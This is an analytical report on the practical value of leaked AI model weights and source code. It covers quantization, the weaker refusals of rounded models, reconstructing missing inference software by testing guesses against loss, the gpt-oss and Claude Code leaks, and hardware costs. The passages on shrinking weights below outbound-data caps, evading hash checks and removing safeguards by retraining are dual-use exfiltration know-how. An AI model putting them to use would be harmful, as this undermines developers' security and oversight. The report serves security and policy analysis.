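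Rounded models may also reason at greater length. At 3 bits, the 30-billion-weight model wrote 19% to 60% more reasoning than the original, which offsets some of the time that smaller weights save. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 85.6% to 47.0% on a mathematics test at 3 bits, while its reasoning became 4.5 times as long. At 4 bits the losses are usually slight, and *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) rated 4-bit weights as nearly lossless for reasoning models and 3-bit weights as risky.

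Retries can hide the damage that quantization does to an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through simulated customer-service tasks at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7% of the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The final score barely moved because the test allows ten failed calls before it ends the attempt. With a limit of two, the 4-bit version would have trailed the 16-bit version by 16.7 points.

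Errors rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and task. Models that seldom made such mistakes at 16 bits mostly made few at 4 bits, and 8-bit rounding caused no significant harm. A leaked model that is already reliable may therefore stay reliable after rounding, but one with a weakness will probably show it more often, which matters most in work that allows few mistakes.

Other tests of agents are less reassuring about 4-bit quantization. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that Dong and colleagues found losses of only 1% to 3% in tool use but 10% to 15% in realistic applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that some 4-bit coding agents solved about as many problems as the originals but used different approaches and failed in different ways.

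All these agent tests used models far smaller than frontier models. For a very large model, the closest evidence comes from NVIDIA (2026), which converted Kimi K3 to a different 4-bit format and reduced parts of its attention layers to 8 bits. All six scores, including those for tool use and software work in a terminal, changed by less than one point. But the experts were already at 4 bits, so this was a mild change, and the download remained about 1.6 TB.

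### Effect on refusals

Rounding can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked 45 rounded versions of six models. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, caused most of the large drops, but llama.cpp's 4-bit versions changed refusals by less than three points, so the number of bits does not explain the drops by itself. Versions at 5 to 8 bits changed refusals about as little.

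The largest model in that study had 7 billion weights, and the worst results came from models with fewer than 3 billion, so the effect on a frontier model is unknown. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more. The effect matters little for containment, because anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals by further training.

### How much of the obstacle remains

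Keys and source code cannot be rounded and still work. A key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. Someone missing the last 8 bits of a 128-bit key can try all 256 possibilities, but each further missing bit doubles the work, and missing half the key leaves about 18 billion billion possibilities. Source code with missing characters usually fails to compile, although a person can still read the rest for flaws or ideas. The need for an exact copy does little to protect keys or source code, because both are small enough to copy whole.

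For a trillion-parameter model, the savings look like this:

| Form of the weights | Bits per weight | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | Through a 1 Mbit/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 16 | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Lossless compression | 10.6 | 1.3 TB | 29 hours | 123 days |
| 8-bit | 8 | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 4-bit with scales | 4.5 | 563 GB | 12.5 hours | 52 days |
| Uneven 2-bit | 2.7 | 338 GB | 7.5 hours | 31 days |

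Rounding cuts a 16-bit model to between a third and a sixth of its size with a modest loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found in January 2026 that weights can be compressed much further if they don't have to be usable while compressed, though its main tests used small models. Even at 338 GB, the file is more than 8,000 times as large as a million lines of source code.

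The saving also depends on how many bits per weight the developer's file already uses. Kimi K3's weights already average about 4.5 bits across the whole file, so going down to 2.7 would save only about 40%. A company may also have already rounded the copies it runs for customers, because that makes them cheaper to run. A thief who takes one of those copies gets a smaller file without any extra work, but has less room to shrink it further.

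A developer that relies on capping outgoing data should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest useful version of its model rather than the files it stores. It can offset a sixfold reduction in model size by making the cap six times lower, as long as legitimate traffic still fits under it.

No such remedy exists after a leak. One person with suitable computers can round the model's weights and share the smaller version for everyone else to download. At 338 GB, it would fit on many laptops and within a one-terabyte monthly data limit, and it would need less memory to run. Volunteers already do this for models that developers publish. The maker of *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, for example, asks for donations towards the cost of storing such files. At 2.5 bits per weight, that model's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 875 GB, a little over half the size of the original files. A Mistral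 model that leaked in 2024 was also a quantized version.

Rounding also makes leaked copies harder to block. Each version has its own hashes, so a website that checks uploads only against the hashes of the original files will miss every rounded copy.

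## The software needed to make leaked weights work

A complete copy of a model's weights, rounded or not, can't be used without software to run it. Leaked source code also depends on things the leak may not include, and usually on more of them than weights do.

### Why leaked source code often does not run

A compiler must translate most source code into instructions before a processor can run it. A build system runs the compiler on each file, joins the results with libraries (ready-made code, often from other companies) and packages everything as a finished program. A leak may contain the company's own code but lack a library licensed from a supplier, the ten-year-old compiler that the code needs, or an internal tool. The build fails when it reaches a missing piece, so someone with 99% of the code may have no working program until they write a substitute for the rest. A hobbyist who compiled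 the leaked Windows XP code in 2020 found that several parts were missing, including the program that handles logging in.

A program that compiles may still need settings, data and servers to work. A search engine finds nothing without its index of web pages, and an online game may have no world to load if the company's servers refuse the connection. Companies also tend to keep passwords and keys apart from the code that uses them, so leaked code usually lacks them.

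### The three things weights need

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion weights, is a convenient example because the company published everything needed to run it.

An inference engine first needs a description of the model's architecture: which calculations the model performs, in what order and with what settings. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, each with 128 experts, and uses four of them for each token. A copy of its settings file, Hugging Face's *AlphaMind / original /config.json*, is 377 bytes, far too small for a cap on outgoing data to slow its transfer. Because the settings are only numbers, the engine also needs code that uses them correctly.

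The second requirement is a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model works with and turns the model's output back into text. The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token, producing a list of a few megabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this model's vocabulary as 201,088 tokens. Without the list, someone with the weights could see the model produce token number 50,000 but not know what text it stood for. Working out the list from the weights would be like solving a code with 200,000 symbols. That wasn't necessary for this model because OpenAI had made the tokenizer public. It extends the one the company uses for closed models such as GPT-4o.

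The software must also lay out conversations in the format the model was trained on. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format that uses special tokens to separate messages, mark who wrote them and keep the model's reasoning apart from its final answer. The model card says that using this format correctly is critical for getting the best results. If someone with leaked weights gets the format wrong, the model will probably run but answer badly, and they may blame the weights.

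Finally, someone has to supply the inference engine. Writing a fast one takes specialists a long time, but several are free, including llama.cpp and vLLM, which suits servers. vLLM publishes ready-made setups for models from more than 40 developers. If an engine already supports a model's design, starting the model takes very little skill. SEBK4C's *Ornith-1.0-397B Featherweight* gives two commands for a version with 397 billion weights. The first installs llama.cpp, and the second downloads the model and runs it. The user needs enough memory for a 119.5 GB file but does not need to understand how the software works.

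The claim that leaked weights "just run" is fair for models of a familiar design, but less certain for a closed model whose design nobody outside the company has seen.

### What a holder can learn from the file

A weight file stores its numbers in tables called tensors, and each has a name and a shape (its number of rows and columns). A good deal follows from these. In gpt-oss-120b, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, which gives both the size of the vocabulary and the length of the lists. Each expert's weights fill the equivalent of three tables of 2,880 by 2,880. With 128 experts in each of 36 layers, that makes:

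3 × 2,880 × 2,880 × 128 × 36 ≈ 114.7 billion weights

Some model files include a plain description of the model's design. The listing for Ollama's *qwen3-next:80b-a3b-instruct-fp16*, a Chinese open-weight model in a format for personal computers, gives the name of the architecture, the number of layers and experts, and the longest text the model accepts. A developer doesn't need to put such labels in files meant for its own inference engine.

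Tables alone do not settle how the calculation uses them. For gpt-oss-120b, the gaps would look like this:

| What the tensors show | What the holder still has to work out |
|---|---|
| 128 experts in each layer | That each token uses four of them |
| An attention table 4,096 numbers wide | Whether this means 64 units ("heads") of 64 numbers or 32 of 128 |
| 64 extra numbers in each layer's attention part | What the numbers are for |
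| Lists of 2,880 numbers for rescaling values between steps | Whether the rescaling comes before or after each block |
| Nothing | That alternate layers look back only 128 tokens |
| Nothing | The function *f* that the experts apply, and its limits |

Some gaps help to fill others. The 64 extra numbers suggest that there are 64 heads. Each number is in fact a bias, *b*, that lets a head ignore all the earlier tokens. An attention head gives every earlier token a score *s* and converts the scores into shares of its attention:

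share of token *i* = e^*s*ᵢ ÷ (e^*b* + Σ e^*s*ⱼ)

Most models leave out the term e^*b*. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and the bias is 2. Each token should get about 11% of the attention, but a holder who leaves out this term gives each 50%.

The experts' function is harder to guess. The common version, SwiGLU, multiplies two numbers, *g* and *h*. OpenAI's model card calls the model's version "unconventional". It limits how large the values can get and adds a residual connection, so the result is *g* × *h* + *g*. If *h* is 0.1, the correct result is 1.1 × *g*, but the common version gives 0.1 × *g*, an eleventh of the correct value. An error like that in all 36 layers would probably ruin the output.

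Someone holding leaked weights can test each guess about the missing software by measuring the model's loss on ordinary text. Guessing evenly among 201,088 tokens gives a loss of 12.2, while a working language model usually scores below 3. A wrong key doesn't show how close it is to the right one, but a better guess about the software often lowers the loss even if other errors remain, so the holder can correct one detail at a time. This method fails when each of two errors ruins the output on its own, because fixing only one then changes little.

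Opinions on how long the work would take vary widely. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant thought that a thief could simply try the standard functions in turn and see which scored best. Another put the effort anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. The same participant recalled that getting Google's Gemma to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation. The upper figure is based on the thief having to reinvent the developer's algorithms, which seems very pessimistic for a model built mostly from published parts, as gpt-oss turned out to be.

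### OpenAI's model files in August 2025

On 1 August 2025, people found what looked like an unreleased OpenAI model on Hugging Face. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes several entries with names such as yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b, on accounts whose members included OpenAI staff. The entries soon disappeared, but a settings file had already leaked and at least one person had downloaded the weights.

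An X user called main_horse, who had downloaded the files, reported that inference failed. main_horse had to guess at details the files did not specify, including the attention bias, the position of the rescaling steps and the experts' function. A discussion followed on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, and frontpage has a copy. The smaller of the two models is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.6 billion of its 20 billion weights for each token. One commenter mistakenly said it used all of them, and another later corrected this. Someone else asked where to find the files now that Hugging Face no longer had them, and got no answer in the thread.

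The files were almost certainly genuine. A screenshot showed the larger model at about 65 GB, and OpenAI's model card later listed its size as 60.8 gibibytes (65.3 GB).

The episode ended on 5 August, when OpenAI released both models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). OpenAI answered the questions that had held up the downloader in the accompanying model card and also published working code, so nobody had any further reason to reconstruct the design from the files. Smol AI (2025) reported immediate support from vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, whose developers had evidently prepared for the release.

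So the weights did not "just run", even though the model had a fairly ordinary design and the downloader had at least some of the settings. But one person's failure over four days is weak evidence of what a skilled team could do in a month. If the developer of a leaked commercial model sells access to it, the holder of the weights can also do something that was not part of this attempt, which is to send the developer's version questions and compare its answers with those from the reconstruction.

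A state that breaks into a developer's network may never face the problem of missing software. Participants in the forum discussion thought that anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal part of the code too. Missing software is a more serious obstacle when only the weights leak, as when an employee uploads the wrong folder. But one capable person can remove that obstacle for everyone by adding the model's design to a free engine and publishing the change. Other users then need only the usual two commands, though each must still pay for hardware. The maintainers of llama.cpp or vLLM could refuse to include the change, but anyone may publish a modified copy of either engine.

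### The Claude Code leak of March 2026

Eight months later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a leading AI product for software developers, but no model weights. Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer, but it gets its instructions from Claude models on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Users receive a compressed form of the code that is very hard to read. For debugging, Anthropic also produces a source map, a file that links the compressed code to the original. Version 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026, included the source map. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) gives the file's size as 59.8 MB, attributes its inclusion to a small mistake in the settings that tell npm which files to leave out, and says the map was enough to reconstruct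 the code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says the map pointed to a zip archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, gives the length of the code as 512,000 lines.

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file and posted a link on X, where millions saw it. Within hours, copies had spread across GitHub. Anthropic told Axios that the leak was caused by human error in packaging the release, not a security breach, and that it exposed no customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said the release process had a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly".

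Fortune (2026) reported that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its code in February 2025, revealing how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems. That leak stayed small. According to the copyright notice that GitHub (2025) published the following month, GitHub disabled a network of 15 repositories, and Anthropic had identified every copy in it.

In 2026 Anthropic used the same tool, a takedown notice under a US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A website that promptly removes material after such a notice is generally not liable for having hosted it. On GitHub, a user can copy someone else's project, or repository, with one click, and the site links the copy, called a fork, to the original. Under the rule in GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, copyright owners must investigate each fork and name it in the notice, since forks can differ a great deal from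 the original. GitHub makes an exception for very large networks of linked repositories. The network in Anthropic's notice had more than 100 repositories, and Anthropic had stated that most of the forks infringed as much as the original did (PiunikaWeb, 2026). GitHub therefore disabled all of them, more than 8,100.

Many of the repositories that GitHub disabled contained no leaked code. Some were developers' forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which holds examples and documentation. The leaked copy had probably joined the same fork network, which would explain why a notice about it also affected those forks. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the takedown an abuse of the law. Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit it to the 96 forks listed in the notice, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit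 legit GitHub forks*. Those 96 were about 1% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled. Cherny said the wider takedown was "not intentional", and a colleague attributed it to a communication mistake.

By then, exact copies of the code had reached file-sharing networks and GitLawb, a decentralised service where legal notices have little effect. Other developers had started to rewrite the program. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used an AI tool to convert it from TypeScript to Python and published the result as Claw-Code. Within hours, tens of thousands of GitHub users had marked it as a favourite. PiunikaWeb described a popular rewrite called OpenCode that works with models from many companies, so its users do not need Anthropic.

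Orosz argued that a clean-room rewrite in Python breaks no copyright and that Anthropic could not have it removed, but this may be too confident. In a true clean-room rewrite, one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the original writes new code from that description. A conversion made in hours from the leaked files looks more like a translation, and copyright usually covers translations. Anthropic's position has a weakness too, because AI wrote much of Claude Code and it is unclear how far copyright protects AI-written code. In practice, the rewrites were still online in early April, when many of the direct copies were gone.

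PiunikaWeb also reported suspicious npm packages that targeted people who tried to build the leaked code. When code depends on a library missing from the public registry, anyone can publish a malicious package under the missing name and wait for people to install it.

### What people can do with each kind of leak

The Claude Code leak was valuable mainly because people could read the source code. Axios counted dozens of features that Anthropic had apparently finished but not launched, and IBTimes UK described several of them, including a background program that tidies the product's memory overnight. Rivals could see how Claude Code coordinates several agents and how it decides whether a command needs the user's permission. A programmer who disliked that permission rule could find and change the code for it.

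Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Someone with Claude's weights would find no list of planned features and could not look up the rule by which the model decides to refuse a request. But they could use everything the model had learned, and could change how it behaves by training it further on suitable examples, without knowing what any weight does. Developers routinely adapt open-weight models this way, and others use the same method to remove safeguards.

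Leaked code and leaked weights are therefore useful to different people. Reading 512,000 lines of code at ten seconds each would take about 1,400 hours, and understanding them takes a programmer, whereas anyone can ask a working model a question. Leaked code can still make leaked weights more useful, because a model needs a program like Claude Code to edit files and run commands. Free programs of that kind existed before March 2026, so the code leak probably added little for anyone who might later obtain Claude's weights.

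AI tools are reducing the work needed to use both leaked source code and leaked weights. Jin's conversion took hours, but would have taken a team months by hand. The same tools can write the missing parts of an inference engine, test them by measuring the model's loss and try again, which makes a secret architecture a weaker defence than it was in August 2025. They offer no similar shortcut for turning leaked weights into a model that no longer counts as a copy. The nearest equivalent to Claw-Code is distillation, which still requires training a new model.

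## The hardware needed to run leaked weights

Each user of a leaked model needs a machine that can run it, even though one programmer can supply the missing software for everyone. Leaked keys and source code rarely require special hardware. Any home computer that can play a high-definition disc can also decrypt one with the AACS key, and the same was true of DVDs after hackers broke their encryption in 1999. An ordinary PC can compile most leaked source code. A frontier model, by contrast, needs a great deal of fast memory.

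### Memory

An inference engine works best with all the weights in memory, because it can't tell in advance which experts the next token will need. It also needs working space for the text in progress. The attention layers compute numbers for each token that they will need again for later tokens, and the engine stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adds up the total like this:

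memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, and it uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 4.5 bits per weight, the weights take up 563 GB. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache at 280 MB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, so one of 128,000 tokens would need about 4.5 GB. The cache is small because Moonshot AI designed the model to compress it. Overhead adds a few gigabytes.

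A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, or 141 GB per chip. Loading the weights leaves about 565 GB, enough for roughly 2,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens or 125 of 128,000 tokens. Eight of the older H100 chips have 640 GB, so the model still fits, but with only 77 GB to spare. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would need two H200 servers or one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

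### Speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must read every active weight from memory. For a single user, reading takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The example model reads 32 billion weights at 4.5 bits each, or 18 GB, for every token.

| Where the weights are | Capacity | Bandwidth | Limit for one user |
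|---|---|---|---|
| A fast solid-state disk | Several TB | 7 GB/s | 0.4 tokens a second |
| Ordinary computer memory | 768 GB | 100 GB/s | 5.6 tokens a second |
| The largest MacBook Pro | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | The weights do not fit |
| Eight H200 chips | 1,128 GB | 38,400 GB/s | About 2,100 tokens a second |

If the model used all its weights for every token, as older designs do, the computer with ordinary memory would need 5.6 seconds per token. Developers adopted mixture-of-experts designs largely to make their own inference cheaper, but these designs also make a leaked copy run about 31 times faster on slow hardware.

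Measured speeds are lower than the limit. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-weight model ran at 8 to 12 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with a bandwidth of 546 GB/s. The model reads 40 GB per token, so the limit was 13.7. The difference is much greater on large servers, because the chips spend time exchanging results. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a Kimi model on Nvidia hardware. The closest match came from assuming that a server uses about 30% of its bandwidth and loses another 5 milliseconds on each token. With those values, eight H200 chips would give a single user about 150 tokens a second, still far faster than anyone reads.

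The machine must also process the user's text before it answers, and arithmetic speed limits this step. Each token takes about two operations per active weight, or 64 billion operations, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes more than 500 trillion. A server does that in well under a second, but a home processor that manages a trillion operations a second needs more than eight minutes. This delay matters a lot for agents, which read far more text than they write.

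### Prices in late 2026

Most people who want to run a very large model rent the hardware by the hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In July, Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* listed an H200 at $3.49 an hour from Hyperbolic itself and an eight-chip H200 server at $50.44 an hour from CoreWeave, a larger cloud company. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave 28 November prices for two newer chips: $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

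| Eight chips of this type | Memory | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | $22–28 | $16,000–21,000 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | $28–50 | $20,000–37,000 |
| B200 | About 1.5 TB | $76 | $56,000 |
| B300 | About 2.3 TB | $87 | $63,000 |

Buying a server with eight H100 chips costs $200,000 to $320,000, with a wait of 6 to 12 months, according to GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026). GMI Cloud rents out chips, so it has an interest in making buying look unattractive, but its price per chip is in line with Epoch AI's figure of $34,000 for an H100 at release. At $28 an hour, the purchase price would pay for 10 to 16 months of continuous rental.

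People who can afford the hardware can't always get it. SemiAnalysis compared finding chips to rent in early 2026 to booking seats on the last flight out. A shortage like that would delay a newcomer with leaked weights like everyone else, though it is easier to find eight chips than eight thousand.

### Who can run one copy

A hobbyist can run the example model slowly at home on a computer with at least 563 GB of memory. That is several times what a normal desktop has, and it costs thousands of dollars. At 5.6 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes three minutes and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning takes an hour. Gaming graphics cards are much faster but have much less memory. Eighteen of Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 cards would be needed to hold the weights. At the 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, they would cost nearly $45,000, and they would need more power than a household socket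 can supply.

Renting is the more realistic choice. A weekend on eight H200 chips costs about $1,350 at the lowest of the prices above, which some enthusiasts would pay out of curiosity. Renting is a poor deal for everyday use, because a single user getting 150 tokens a second for $28 an hour pays about $52 per million tokens, while Moonshot AI charged $4 per million for Kimi K2.6's output in May. Moonshot can charge less because its chips serve many customers with each reading of the weights. A hobbyist would have to value the leaked model's extra ability or lack of filters highly to pay thirteen times as much.

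For a criminal group, the same server costs $20,000 to $37,000 a month. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, predicted that terrorist groups would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen frontier model. That may be true for a small cell with little money, or for a model that needs enormous computation for each task. It seems wrong for an established fraud or ransomware gang using a trillion-weight model, since a single server has memory for more than a hundred long conversations at once. Such a gang probably has more to fear from the rental company's identity checks than from the price.

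Hardware does not stop a company of any size from running one copy, because a month's rent for the hardware is less than many companies pay a few engineers. The company has more reason to worry about the law than about hardware. A state with its own data centres does not need to rent hardware.

These differences apply to people who run the model themselves. Anyone with enough hardware could also let others use the model over the internet, free or for a fee, and those users would need only a browser.

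### Running thousands of agents

Someone with one server can use a leaked model as a very able assistant, but a frontier developer can run far more copies. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Many of the larger harms that people fear from a stolen model, such as searching for flaws in thousands of programs at once or doing a research laboratory's work, depend on running many copies.

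Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough calculation of the hardware needed. About 48,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks existed in late 2025. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens a second they could produce together if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and each user got at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing that total by the number of racks gives the output per rack, which is the basis for the following figures for 10,000 agents. The figures assume a rent of $10 per chip per hour.

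| Text that each agent has to take in | Agents per rack | Chips for 10,000 agents | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 12,000 | 60 | $5 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,600 | 200 | $18 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 300 | 2,400 | $210 million |

The amount of text matters so much because every agent has its own KV cache, and the chips must read the whole cache for each new token. An agent working on a large program can easily need 128,000 tokens or more. The last row may be too pessimistic because Epoch AI treated each request as new, but real agents can reuse much of what they have already read.

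Running 10,000 agents on demanding work costs roughly 70 to 1,100 times as much as renting one server at the cheapest rates. Most criminal gangs that can pay for the server couldn't afford this. A large company could afford the agents but would have trouble hiding them, and a major state could run them without much difficulty.

Ord argues that stealing weights will save relatively little if developers get most of their improvements by having models think for longer. Inference would then make up most of the expense of using a model at scale, and a thief would still have to pay for it. In Ord's scenario, training stays at about the level of GPT-5 while the computation spent on each task rises a hundredfold, so the same chips run a hundredth as many copies. The argument weakens if developers keep putting more ability into the weights themselves, because a thief gets that ability without paying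 for the training.

But Ord also pointed out that someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks, such as getting hold of a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't need to run the model at scale. They can spend heavily on a single question, and the longer thinking may make more models capable enough to help. The cost of hardware offers little protection against that kind of use.

### How the hardware barrier is falling

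In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming card to match the best models. It chose the strongest open models that would fit on the best card of the day at 4 bits per weight, which meant up to about 28 billion weights on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to their scores and another to the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average gap between the lines in months. The gap was 7.4 months on a set of graduate-level science questions, 7.3 on a broad knowledge test, 6.3 on a combined index and 12.4 on a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

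Epoch AI warned that developers of small models may tune them to well-known tests, which would make the real delay longer. *How far behind are open models* later supported this warning with evidence that open models of any size trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI's estimate also allowed for only 8,000 tokens of text, too few for much of the work that agents do.

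The models that a laptop could run improved quickly after that. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* identified the best open model that would run at 5 tokens a second or more on the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale. On a combined index of tests, the best model scored 10 in May 2024, 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The laptop had 128 GB of memory throughout. The scores are for models with unrounded weights, so the rounded versions that run on the laptop would do slightly worse. In April 2026 a 27-billion-weight model scored 46 and needed only 15 GB, so it fits easily on a gaming card. Less than nine months earlier, OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 33 and takes up about four times as much memory.

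The delay for today's best models may be longer. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), which organises conferences for programmers, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as able as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, and called this estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 is an open model, and by Epoch AI's measure, open models have been about four months behind closed ones since January. Together, these two delays would put frontier ability on a gaming card after nearly two years. Six months therefore looks like a lower limit for late 2026, and a delay of one to two years is more plausible for difficult work.

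All these estimates compare a large model with a *different*, smaller one released later, so they don't imply that someone who downloads a leaked trillion-weight model could run it on a gaming card a year later. The leaked model would still need 563 GB of memory, or 338 GB if the holder rounds its weights to 2.7 bits. The memory limit on the best MacBook Pro did not change in two years, and its bandwidth grew by only about half. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years. On that trend, a server that rents for $28 an hour would rent for $14 in mid-2029. Rents don't follow the trend smoothly, though, and H100 and H200 prices rose in the last week of November 2026.

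The hardware needed to run a particular leaked model gets cheaper much more slowly than the hardware needed for the same level of ability. Someone who waits a year for an affordable machine may find that a free model can already do what they wanted the leaked one for.

### Harms that need little hardware

In a January 2026 study, RAND researcher Puri examined how much hardware a malicious person would need to cause harm with models of under 30 billion weights. Puri worked out what AI would have to produce to match four kinds of campaign, three based on particular past cases and the fourth on a common type of fraud.

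| Campaign | Past case | Output to match |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a US company that lost more than $46 million in 2015 | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Political posts | A network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts active around the Brexit vote | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude pictures | About 100,000 images in one to three months |
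| Voice fraud | Calls in which a cloned voice asks relatives for money | A spoken reply within a second or two |

Puri measured how much computation each piece of text, image or sound took on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Puri then ran simulations with different model sizes, text lengths and amounts of available time, probably covering thousands of combinations. The upper limits were raised tenfold to allow for work the study had left out. Ten V100s were enough for every campaign. They could be bought on eBay for a few thousand dollars, and US export rules did not cover them.

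The study measured only whether the hardware could produce the material in time, and did not run any campaigns. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, but other experiments provide fairly strong evidence that they are for persuasion and fakery. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more persuasive on political questions than a human control group. In others, people spotted fake faces and cloned voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

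The same workloads show that a slow computer barely limits some uses of a leaked frontier model. The 65,000 posts, at up to 100 tokens each, come to at most 6.5 million tokens. The example model would write them in about 13 days when running from ordinary memory at 5.6 tokens a second, just inside the two weeks. The 10,000 fraudulent emails, at up to 500 tokens each, would take about 10 days. Long reasoning before each message would slow the model greatly, but such messages hardly need it.

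Puri argues that the scale of an attack and the damage it does are often unrelated, so limits on computing power may not prevent serious harm even if they keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. The Brexit network was small by computing standards, and one design for a deadly pathogen could need very little computation. Puri concedes that scale matters for mass surveillance and drone swarms. Hardware limits would therefore be most effective against uses that need many agents at once and least effective against those where a few thousand words are enough.

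### Controlling chips instead of files

Governments can count chips more easily than copies of a file, which they can't count at all. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and by late 2025 Nvidia's designs accounted for more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, about 1,000 watts each. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025 before partly relaxing them later that year. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they are public, and that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain.

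A government can also require cloud providers to check who their customers are before renting out large amounts of computing power. Khawam's account of an event in June 2026 suggests that these checks are difficult in practice. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. With a leaked model, dozens of rental companies would have to carry out the checks, and none of them could switch the model off everywhere.

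Someone whom a provider would refuse can rent through a shell company or reseller that passes the check and conceals the real user. EconoTimes' sample of H100 advertisements in October covered 34 providers, so a customer turned away by one has many others to try. Running a leaked model also doesn't look unusual, because customers rent servers to run models of their own choice, and a provider that respects their privacy cannot easily tell a leaked model from an open one.

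Criminals can also run a leaked model on a hacked cloud account. They have used hacked accounts for years to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. A server at $48 an hour adds more than $1,100 a day to the victim's bill. Many companies would notice that within days, so a hacked account suits a short job better than a long-running operation.

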